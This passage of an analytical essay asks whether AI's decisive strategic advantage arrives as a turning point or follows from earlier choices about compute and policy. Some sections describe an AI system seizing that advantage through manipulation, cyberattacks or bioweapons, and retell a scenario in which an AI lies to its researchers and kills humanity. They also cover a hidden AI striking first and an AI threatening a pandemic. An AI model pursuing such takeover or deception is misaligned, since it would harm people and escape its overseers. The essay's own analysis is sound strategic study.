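# Is the arrival of a decisive strategic advantage the turning point of the AI transition, or the result of earlier choices?

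## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what is disputed about its arrival

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let whoever has it dominate the world. The phrase comes from writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people expect that the first state, company or machine to command AI far beyond human ability would gain such a lead. Some writers treat the arrival of that lead as the turning point of the AI transition. Others think earlier decisions about computer chips, laboratories and government policy will have settled most of what matters by then.

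A state might spend months asking its newest AI systems to look for weaknesses in other countries' arsenals, and learn one week that it could disable every rival's nuclear weapons before anyone had time to fire. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts this ability as a decisive strategic advantage, as long as the state would escape unacceptable damage in return. A handful of officials would then have to choose whether to strike, threaten to strike, use the threat to get a treaty, or keep quiet and do nothing, and their choice could greatly change the rest of the century. The future might seem to be decided by these officials that week, but perhaps it was decided earlier by the people who spent years buying chips and building power stations while other countries didn't or couldn't. Without that earlier work, the state wouldn't have the AI systems that gave the officials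 their choice.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason to take the buyers seriously. A country that wanted a scientific breakthrough used to need the best people in the field and a way to coordinate them. But if a problem is well defined and anyone can easily check a proposed solution, it makes sense to set AI agents on it even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance, because a country with enough computing power (compute) can make a great many attempts. Success would then depend less on scarce experts and more on who had secured the compute. This argument doesn't apply well to a disarming strike, since nobody can easily check that one would work, but it might apply better to much of the weapons research behind such a strike.

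### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) quotes his definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". People who want their country to race for powerful AI rarely use Bostrom's term, but Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that they mean the same thing. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". The holder is the actor that has the advantage, and the arrival is the moment or short period when the holder first has it.

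A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it, is an ability that its holder may choose not to use. The usual comparison is with the early Cold War, when for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew that this would not last. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. It is less clear whether the United States really had a decisive strategic advantage in those years. A reader commenting on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing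 a few more cities would have crippled it.

For Pimpale, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own keeps improving. The reasoning is that a weapon hardly counts if its owner would never use it. A terrorist group might accept using a germ that killed 99 percent of humanity, but a democracy could not consider it. This definition is sensible for assessing threats but works badly in a dispute about timing, because it treats whether the holder would act as part of whether there is a holder at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) instead requires that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely, which makes the advantage's arrival decisive almost by definition. Bostrom's definition leaves open both whether the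 holder would act and whether its position would last.

Patell and Guest distinguish having the advantage from using it. They call it "trampling" when a state uses the advantage to undermine another country's survival, and their paper is about how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could.

The advantage also depends on what everyone else has at the time, so a state can lose it without its own technology getting any worse. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the forum's reference wiki, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI systems might be decisive against rivals who still had current ones, but not against rivals who were only slightly behind. To illustrate the sort of gap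 it means, the paper puts the leader at 30 and its competitors at 15 on a scale of capability. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that if capability grew gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough parity.

Domination requires more than destruction. An AI system that wiped out humanity and perished in the attempt would not have dominated anything. Sotala uses a separate term, "major strategic advantage", for the lesser ability to put human society at catastrophic risk, meaning ten million deaths or more. Great superiority doesn't guarantee domination either. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weak example, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no industrial country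 has much to gain there. A reader in Grace's group offered the opposite example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spanish had help from disease and from large numbers of local rebels. These cases suggest that the size of a technological gap is a poor predictor of whether the stronger side can get what it wants.

Perhaps nobody will ever have a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear" that one can exist, because the holder would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones.

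### Routes to the advantage

A state seeking a decisive strategic advantage by military means would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to hit almost all of an enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. Pimpale lists other ways around deterrence, such as killing the leaders who would order the retaliation, or making the retaliation survivable with shelters and missile defence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds cyberattacks that disable the retaliatory forces. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, so that a country with a lead in AI could build the necessary forces while weaker ones struggled to build countermeasures in time. *Superintelligence Strategy*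 (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue adversaries but nuclear deterrence still works, from a "strategic monopoly", in which deterrence no longer works. Only the strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

An economic route to a decisive strategic advantage would not require a strike. In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined AI research capacity suddenly becoming the most valuable thing in the world, which would raise one company's share of the world's resources from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and expected states to confiscate a dominant firm's assets well before the firm could seize the states' assets.

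Someone could also seize a leading state from inside. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled a superintelligent system for a few hours, or military coup plotters who held one for a few days, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Secrecy matters more here than in a contest between states, because a hidden drone swarm is useful to a laboratory only until its government finds out. A successful coup would change who holds the advantage but leave the country's lead over other countries roughly the same.

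Finally, an AI system could take the advantage for itself. Sotala argues that it would not have to surpass humans at everything. Enough skill at manipulating people, attacking computer networks or making biological weapons might suffice. It would not have to escape either, since its owners might release it for profit or officially keep it as an adviser whose advice nobody dares to ignore. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that racing to build such systems for national advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy, because the state that wins the race might not end up holding the advantage.

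### Terms for what comes before and after

How suddenly the advantage could arrive depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement speeds up the next. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. If the process took hours or weeks, the first project to enter it would probably finish before any other started. Pimpale expects it to take months to years if current methods continue, which would give several projects time to go through it together and make a decisive lead less likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's view that in a rapid explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

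A holder might use the advantage to create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a self-enforcing moral code that everyone followed would all be singletons by his definition. A singleton could therefore come about by agreement, without a holder imposing it, and a holder could choose not to create one.

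Lock-in is a state in which an arrangement has become very hard to reverse for a very long time. *What is lock-in?*, a LessWrong post, gives a version by the physicist Jess Riedel that builds on Bostrom's idea. In his version, if the singleton is an AI with human-level or greater general ability, and its values never change, those values are locked in. A singleton does not have to mean lock-in, because a world republic with real elections would be a singleton and its citizens could still change its course.

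The last term comes from political science. Scholars of how institutions form often divide history into long stable periods and brief ones in which much more is possible. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period must be short compared with the process it sets off, and the probability must be higher than it is before and after the juncture.

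Dramatic change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a critical juncture. A period in which people nearly changed an institution and then left it alone can be one. According to Capoccia and Kelemen, a tipping point is not. When a cause builds up for a long time and finally crosses a threshold, the outcome may change very fast, but its probability was rising all along, and there was no short period in which choices mattered unusually much. If the state with the disarming strike had built its lead steadily for ten years, the week in which it crossed the threshold was a tipping point in determining who would hold the advantage, however sudden it felt to the officials.

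Political scientists have a dispute similar to the one between the buyers and the officials. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures*, a later survey of the field, describes one group of scholars who explain the outcome of a juncture mostly by antecedent conditions, the circumstances already in place when it begins. In their accounts, a common shock hits several countries and magnifies existing differences between them. Another group looks at what powerful people chose during the juncture. Capoccia belongs to the second group, but accepts that people have real choices only within a range of options set by prior conditions.

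### Four questions about the outcome

Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that a juncture is critical for some particular thing. A few years that remake a country's party system may leave its type of regime untouched. The dispute about AI usually goes on without this precaution, with both sides arguing over what decides "the future" or "the outcome". At least four questions hide in those words:

- Does anyone get the advantage?
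- Who gets it?
- Does the holder use it?
- What does the holder use it for?

Different people could settle, at different times, whether anyone gets a decisive strategic advantage, who gets it, whether they use it, and for what purpose. Whether anyone gets it depends on how far apart the leading actors are, whether nuclear deterrence survives, and whether rivals sabotage the leader first. Who gets it depends on compute and on how far ahead particular laboratories are, but because a coup is possible, knowing which country has the advantage may not be enough to tell who controls it. Whether the holder uses it depends partly on nerve and conscience, as American restraint in the early Cold War suggests. Holders who decide to act could still have very different aims. One might annex its neighbours, while another might put all nuclear weapons under an international body and then step back.

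Someone can consistently believe that the chip purchases of the 2020s will settle who gets the advantage, and that nothing has yet settled what the holder will do with it. On this view, the imaginary state's week of discovery was not a critical juncture for who held the advantage, since by then no choice by the officials could have put another country in its place. It could still be the most critical week in history for what came next. Much of the apparent disagreement between the buyers' party and the officials' party could disappear in this way, if one side is talking about who gets the advantage and the other about what it is used for.

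Some of the disagreement would remain, because early choices may shape the holder's goals as well as who the holder is. The people who bought the chips may also have influenced which officials were in charge, what the law let those officials do and what advice their AI systems gave them. If the holder is an AI system, its goals could even be set first, since its developers may fix them during training, long before anyone can tell whether that system will gain the advantage.

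## The case that the arrival of overwhelming superiority is the decisive moment

People who side with the officials think that the long-term future stays open until someone gains the advantage, and that the holder then decides it. Bostrom made much of the case in *Superintelligence*. Leopold Aschenbrenner turned it into a call for American urgency in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. Put together, the argument has four premises:

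1. Until someone has the advantage, rivals check one another, so nobody can carry out a plan for the whole world.
2. The arrival of the advantage removes that check.
3. The holder can then choose among very different futures.
4. The holder can make its choice last.

Supporters conclude that whoever acts when a decisive advantage arrives has more power over the long-term future than anyone had before. Their premises concern what the holder does with the advantage, not who the holder will be. On that question, they argue that if the last stretch of progress is very fast, tiny differences between rivals will determine who wins, and nobody could have picked the winner years earlier.

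### Rivals check one another until the arrival

No government today could impose its economic system or its religion on everyone else, because other states would resist, some of them with nuclear weapons. Companies face checks too. Bostrom pointed out that rivals can copy a leading firm's ideas, and that its own government can tax it, break it up or take it over. Even a company with the best AI in the world would therefore be poorly placed to decide what the world should look like.

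This premise is hard to dispute as a claim about plans, but much of history happens without a plan. Nobody planned for English to become the working language of international science. Thousands of separate decisions about chips, laws and laboratories might similarly narrow the future without anyone planning the result. Supporters can answer that the holder of a decisive advantage could undo most of what those decisions had produced, since it could overrule anyone who wanted to keep it. This answer assumes that the holder is free to choose.

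### The advantage would remove the check

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which came from a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

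He then argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, could complete a century of military research in less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal ten or more years of ordinary progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have about the same advantage as the coalition had in 1991.

These forecasts date from 2024, including Aschenbrenner's suggestion that general AI might arrive around 2027, but the military claim is still current. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that AI "resets the whole game board" of geopolitics. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each assigned to military strategy, weapons research, making drones, and so on. He suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

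The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it appears from the casualty figures. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped short of Baghdad, leaving Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. The war showed that a military with a technological lead can destroy an army in the field, but not that it can dominate a country, let alone the world.

Aschenbrenner argued that even nuclear deterrence would fail. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is conjecture about weapons that nobody has built, and whatever combination the attacker relied on would have to work almost perfectly the first time. Experts disagree about what to expect. OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders for a paper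 on AI and international security, and reports that the technical uncertainty is deep enough to allow incompatible pictures of the future.

If deterrence survives, rivals can still check the leading country. The best reply is that, by Bostrom's definition, an actor doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage if rivals can still deter it from dominating them, so the advantage can't arrive until deterrence has gone. I think this reply works, but it makes the whole argument depend on the advantage arriving at all. The argument gives no guidance about a world in which one country is far ahead but others can still destroy its cities. Such a world might never have a decisive moment, however large the lead became.

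### The holder could choose among very different futures

Bostrom asked whether a group that gained the advantage would use it to suppress competitors and form a singleton, and he listed several reasons why people might hold back. Most states wouldn't risk all their territory for a ten percent chance of expanding it tenfold. Some leaders have moral rules that they won't break for any gain. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which makes a sensible leader wary of an untried and irreversible step. War is also expensive and horrible, which helps explain why the United States didn't exploit its nuclear monopoly.

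Conspirators also have to fear one another. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone.

He expected most of these restraints to weaken as the gap grew. Leaders who could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would find a first strike much more tempting than American leaders did in the 1940s. They might not need to strike if their AI systems could persuade most people abroad to support disarmament. And if an AI system itself held the advantage, it might have no factions to worry about and might always want more.

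Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) argues that the first country to get superintelligence would have a strong incentive to use it at once, because waiting would let its rivals catch up. Its leaders wouldn't have to be cruel to do this, since they might be able to change a hostile regime without bloodshed.

Supporters of the arrival view tend to overlook that the stronger the incentive to act, the less the holder is really choosing. If nearly anyone in that position would move against rivals, then the holder's decision to do so was predictable long before the arrival. The freedom has to lie in what the holder does afterwards, where the range of options does look wide. A holder that had disarmed its rivals could set up a tyranny or a fair and representative world government. Bostrom doubted that there would be a convincing moral objection to such a government if the holder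 had achieved it through persuasion and meant to benefit everyone.

AI 2027 (2025), the scenario that the Astral Codex Ten post discusses, shows how far apart the outcomes could be. A group of forecasters wrote it as a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Partway through, the company finds signs that its AI has been lying to its researchers, and must decide whether to carry on or go back to a weaker model. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, a committee of company leaders and government officials ends up in control of an obedient superintelligence and uses it with largely good results for the world.

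The good ending depends heavily on who sits on the committee. AI 2027 warns that a small group in that position could seize total power and keep it with the help of loyal AI systems, ignoring the law, the public and even its former allies. This fits the arrival view well. But the decision that separates extinction from survival comes earlier, before OpenBrain has built superintelligence and while a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. The story therefore has at least two turning points, and only the later one, the committee's use of its power, is clearly a decision made by the holder of a decisive advantage.

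The holder might also have much less freedom than the committee does. Its own courts could forbid some uses of the advantage, or its allies could demand a say. Amodei wants to strengthen such limits before anyone can make what he calls "a surprise seizure of power". He proposes that autonomous weapons should be subject to courts and legislation, perhaps with an off switch held by judges or a legal panel. If that worked, the people who wrote the rules would already have made part of the holder's decision.

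A supporter can reply that rules need someone to enforce them, and that a leader with loyal robot soldiers no longer needs the cooperation of human ones. This is a good argument against relying on officers to refuse illegal orders, but it is less convincing when the limits are part of how the AI systems behave. A leader whose weapons were trained to refuse unlawful orders would first have to retrain them or build others, which would take time and probably the help of people who might object.

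### The holder could make its choice last

Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, armies changed sides or crowds filled the streets. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could remove nearly all of these threats to a dictator's rule. Robots that obeyed a single leader would never join a coup, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent and use lie detectors to catch those who hid it.

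Keeping one ruler safe is easier than keeping a set of goals unchanged for longer than any person lives. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman took up the second problem in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They argue that computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in it, so a detailed record of someone's goals need not degrade over time. AI systems could then act on those goals, and because an institution can copy such systems, it would not depend on a human successor who might want something else. If some of the systems began to drift, others could compare them with the originals and restore them.

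An institution like that would still need protection from outsiders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supposed that most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. An actor strong enough to dominate the world could presumably create the same institution without such an agreement.

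This argument is about what the technology would allow, and it doesn't show that anyone would do it. It did fill a gap in Holden Karnofsky's case that this century could be the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that case, called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

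Forethought's more recent *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher Will MacAskill's summary of his own paper, lists institutions enforced by AGI and a global concentration of power among the developments that could have extremely lasting effects. He isn't very confident that they will happen. He also includes the settlement of space and the first immortal beings, neither of which requires anyone to dominate the world. Parts of the future could therefore become fixed without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or long after someone had gained and lost one.

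A common objection is that the advantage wouldn't last long enough to matter. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, and the United States probably couldn't keep a monopoly, just as it couldn't keep one on the atomic bomb. The article makes an exception for an advantage that is immediately decisive, and Bostrom's reply relies on that exception. He argues that a project with a temporary lead could make it last by disabling the projects behind it.

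The length of a lead matters mainly in comparison with the time its holder needs to stop its rivals. A three-month lead would be plenty for a government that could shut down every rival data centre in a week and keep them shut, while a four-year lead might be no use to one that needed five years to agree on what to do.

The holder may also be able to keep its advantage without attacking anyone. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes a process in which better AI, wider use of it and reinvestment of the gains reinforce one another, until rivals can no longer catch up through policy or market competition. This would support the claim that a holder's position can last, but it would give much less support to the claim that one moment is decisive. A gap that widened this way for years would be closer to Capoccia and Kelemen's tipping point than to a critical juncture.

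A lasting advantage poses a further problem for the conclusion, because a holder that is safe from its rivals need not decide anything permanent in its first week, or even its first ten years. Aschenbrenner himself hoped that the winners would resist the temptation to impose a grand plan, "letting radically different values flourish" instead. If they did resist, the long-term future would stay open, and the decisive moment would come later, if at all. Supporters should probably say that the advantage opens a period of unusually great choice, which ends only when the holder commits itself. A short-lived advantage, by contrast, would force the holder to make the whole decision in the days just after the advantage arrived.

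### The argument from abruptness

The chip buyers can accept all four premises and still maintain that compute decides who the holder will be. The reply to them is the argument from abruptness, which starts from the difference between a lead in time, meaning how long the follower needs to catch up, and a gap in ability. Bostrom compared two rivals to cyclists on a steep hill. When the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side, the distance between them grows, even though the second is no further behind in time.

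He also gave an example in which a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to superintelligence and has a six-month lead over the next project. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader then has superintelligence three months before its rival even reaches the crossover. Both projects were in the transition for half of that year, and an observer might have called it a close contest.

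In one of Bostrom's simple models, an AI gets easier to improve as it gets better. Let *I* be the AI's ability and *c* the constant effort of the people improving it. Early on, people do nearly all the work, and the AI's ability grows at the rate *c* × *I*, doubling every eighteen months. From the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, the AI's own effort counts too, and the rate becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and the AI is a thousand times more able within eighteen months of the crossover.

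Suppose a second project follows the same curve one month behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, the follower's AI is about 4 percent less able. When the leader has made its thousandfold gain, the follower's AI is about forty times less able, although the lead is still one month. Bostrom offered the model only as an illustration, and real progress would run into physical limits. But the gap in ability would widen whatever the exact numbers, as long as progress keeps speeding up and the follower can't catch up by copying.

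Gaps of a month or more are normal in technology races. Bostrom looked at six technologies that mattered to the Cold War superpowers, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites, and missiles with several warheads, and found that the follower trailed by one to sixty months.

*AI 2027* builds the same idea into its scenario, in which China is two months behind the United States by August 2027. Chinese AI systems multiply the pace of research by ten and American ones by twenty-five. Both governments have begun to think that a small gap in AI could soon become a critical gap in military power. In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*, the Center for AI Policy finds this part of the scenario convincing, and expects small advantages to compound into an insurmountable lead within a few months once AI does the research.

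Astral Codex Ten argues that the public would still have roughly today's AI when the leader passed human level, because freely available models trail the best private ones by a year or two and the intelligence explosion in the scenario takes only about that long. It adds that there would be no time for a mass campaign or new laws, so how carefully a company handled its AI would depend on its leaders, its safety team and what its other employees would tolerate.

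According to a note added to the scenario in July 2025, updates to its underlying model moved the median forecast for AI that codes better than any human to a year and a half later. This delay does little to weaken the argument from abruptness, which depends on how fast the last stretch is and hardly at all on when it begins.

The argument's weak point is that it conflates the claim that nobody could have known the winner years before with the claim that nothing had determined the winner by then. Abruptness supports the first claim much better than the second, because a small difference at the finish can have an old cause, such as a power station that opened a month late because of a planning dispute six years earlier. If small differences matter as much as supporters think, then small early differences matter too, and the buyers may have chosen the winner without knowing it.

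In AI 2027, the Chinese project moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of compute. China has about 10 percent of the world's supply, while OpenBrain has 20 percent and all American companies combined have 70 percent. The projects are only months apart, but a reader who knew only the compute figures would have expected the Americans to win. The argument from abruptness is much stronger for two laboratories with similar chips, similar staff and the same government. One good idea, or a few weeks lost to a failed training run, could then decide which of them reaches overwhelming superiority first.

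Speed could also leave the holder very little time to think. Bostrom accepted that if the whole transition took days or less, people could do almost nothing except carry out plans they had already made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, illustrates the problem by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

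MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many hard-to-reverse decisions to come in quick succession, and argue that some remedies will work only if people begin them before the intelligence explosion. One of their examples is an agreement to share power afterwards. A leader who already has the advantage has much less reason to sign one. Supporters of the arrival view can fairly answer that the rush need not last. Once the holder of the advantage has disarmed its rivals, it can take years to decide what to do next, and may have superhuman advisers to help. Earlier plans are most likely to shape the decisions it makes before it is secure.

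## The case that the outcome is settled before the advantage arrives

The chip buyers' supporters think that by the time anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, earlier decisions will have made one outcome much more likely than the others. Similarly, a chess player who loses her queen for nothing on move ten has probably lost the game, even if checkmate doesn't come until move forty. Plans that the holder of the advantage has no time to revise are only a small part of the supporters' case.

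"Settled" can only mean "made probable" here. A chess player without a queen sometimes wins because her opponent blunders, and the country with the most chips could fall behind because of a war, a theft or a rival's better idea. Supporters of the early view have to concede this, and it weakens their case. If earlier decisions gave one country a 90 percent chance of gaining the advantage, later events would still decide the matter one time in ten, which is a lot when world domination is at stake.

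Three arguments support the early view, and people often run them together:

- **Allocation:** final influence follows the initial division of resources.
- **Compounding:** a small early lead grows predictably into dominance.
- **The point of no return:** people lose the ability to change course well before anything dramatic happens.

A person could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. Allocation and compounding even contradict each other, since influence can't stay proportional to everyone's starting share and also become concentrated in the hands of whoever started with the most.

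### Influence in proportion to resources

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) begins with a world in which humans control 99 percent of resources and AI systems with goals of their own control the other 1 percent. We might hope that humans would then decide how at least 99 percent of the universe's resources are used in the long run. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. If every group gathered influence as well as the AI systems did, each of the hundred equal competitors could expect a hundredth of the total.

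This reasoning assumes that for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that captures a similar amount of what Christiano calls "flexible influence". Money, land and compute are flexible because their owner can decide later what to do with them. This flexibility matters to humans because they don't yet know what they want from the next million years, whereas an AI system might have a single fixed goal.

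The name comes from a proof about board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any move and then use the same method. The proof only requires that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone steals it.

The mathematics behind Christiano's example comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each of *n* players chooses an action, and the actions determine how the players divide a prize. An unknown fact about the world may also affect the division. The shares are never negative and always add up to one, which is why she calls the game "unit-sum". The game is symmetric, so if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares.

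Suppose that a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than one. Taylor proved that if the coalition knows how its opponents choose their actions, it can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The proof has four steps:

1. The coalition splits into *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the opposing group. Any players left over can do as they like.
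2. Each team chooses its actions by the same method as the opponents. If the opponents toss a coin between two plans, each team tosses its own coin between the same two plans.
3. The teams and the opponents are now the same size and behave in the same way. The game treats everyone alike, so each group expects the same share.
4. The shares add up to one, so the opponents can expect at most 1/*k* and the coalition gets the rest.

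Christiano's example is the case where *k* is 100. The coalition doesn't need to understand why its opponents' strategy works, and it needs no more coordination than they have, because each team only has to coordinate among its own members. Taylor mentions this because a small group would probably find it easier to spy on a large one than the other way round.

The theorem is weaker than the claim that final influence follows initial shares. Its guarantees rise in steps, from a half to two-thirds to three-quarters and so on, so a coalition with 60 percent of the players can count on only half the prize. A comment under Taylor's post points out that no stronger theorem could close this gap, because in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize.

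The theorem also sets only a minimum. In another result from the same post, a bare majority takes nearly everything. The game has 100 players, who each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A coalition of 51 secretly draws a number at random, and all 51 name it. That number is certain to be the most popular, and each outsider has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing it. Together, the 49 outsiders can expect less than 1 percent of the prize, although the rules treat every player alike.

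Proportional influence is therefore an extra claim about the real contest. If it were true of states and companies, the years in which they divided up the world's compute would matter a great deal. But a country that began with 60 percent of the resources would end with about 60 percent of the influence, and its rivals would keep the rest. Nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they had nearly everything to begin with. The allocation argument may show that early decisions settle how much influence each actor ends up with, but it doesn't show that they determine who gains a decisive strategic advantage. It also leaves open what actors do with their share, since flexible influence is by definition useful for many purposes.

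### Where copying fails

The researcher Wei Dai commented on Christiano's post that "assumption" was a misleading word for something Christiano seemed to want people to work towards. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise to adopt for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal of making it true. He had listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Anyone who uses it to show that the future is already settled has to argue separately that it holds.

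The most serious case of failure is a first strike. An actor with 1 percent of the world's resources that could destroy everyone else in one strike would not end up with just 1 percent of the influence. The others could in principle strike first, but they would have to know they had an enemy and where to find it. If that enemy were a hidden AI system, it would be able to locate the humans while they might not know it existed. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this kind of contest, because in her game everyone acts once and no player can remove another.

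This is a big problem for applying the allocation argument to a decisive strategic advantage. A disarming strike is the clearest example of such an advantage, so assuming that these strikes don't happen is very close to assuming that nobody ever gets the advantage.

Threats cause a similar problem, because a side may gain nothing by copying its rival's threat. An AI system might threaten to release a pandemic, and humans couldn't make the same threat in return because the system wouldn't get ill. Two human rivals may also differ in how vulnerable they are to threats. Suppose that a cautious side values winning at 10, its rival's victory at 6 and a ruined planet at 0, while a reckless side values winning at 10 and everything else at 0. Each can threaten a war that has an even chance of ruining the planet or giving victory to the side that made the threat. If the reckless side makes the threat,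 the cautious side expects 3 from fighting and 6 from giving in, so it gives in. If the cautious side makes the same threat, the reckless side expects 0 whether it fights or gives in, so it has no reason to yield, even if the two sides have equal resources.

Some goals are also easier to pursue than others. A company that wants only to grow can check its accounts to see whether its AI systems are doing what it wants. A government that wants its citizens to live good lives has no such check, so it may get less out of the same number of chips. Measurable goals are easier to build institutions around, and simple goals are easier for many people to cooperate on. Humans also have to spend resources on staying alive and sane, which an AI system that cares only about influence could avoid.

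Actors who care less about the distant future tend to spend their resources sooner. Christiano thought this might give AI systems a one-time gain without changing the basic pattern. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time gain could cost humanity much of what the universe has to offer. He added that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

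Many of these failures matter less between two states than between humans and machines. Both states have populations to feed and goals that are hard to measure, and each knows that the other exists. The allocation argument is probably strongest for rival states that can still deter each other. It fails if one of them finds a way around deterrence, which is the case in dispute.

### A small lead that grows

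Supporters of compounding expect one actor to pull away from the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how this could happen through economic growth alone. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it would stay that way if both grew by 3 percent a year.

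AI that could do all human work might change this, because an economy could then turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would keep speeding up, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation *Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y* is an economy's output at time *t*, *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

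Suppose that two countries start with 60 and 40 units of output, that they neither trade nor copy each other's technology, and that the larger one starts out growing at 10 percent a year. The equation gives these figures:

| Years from the start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

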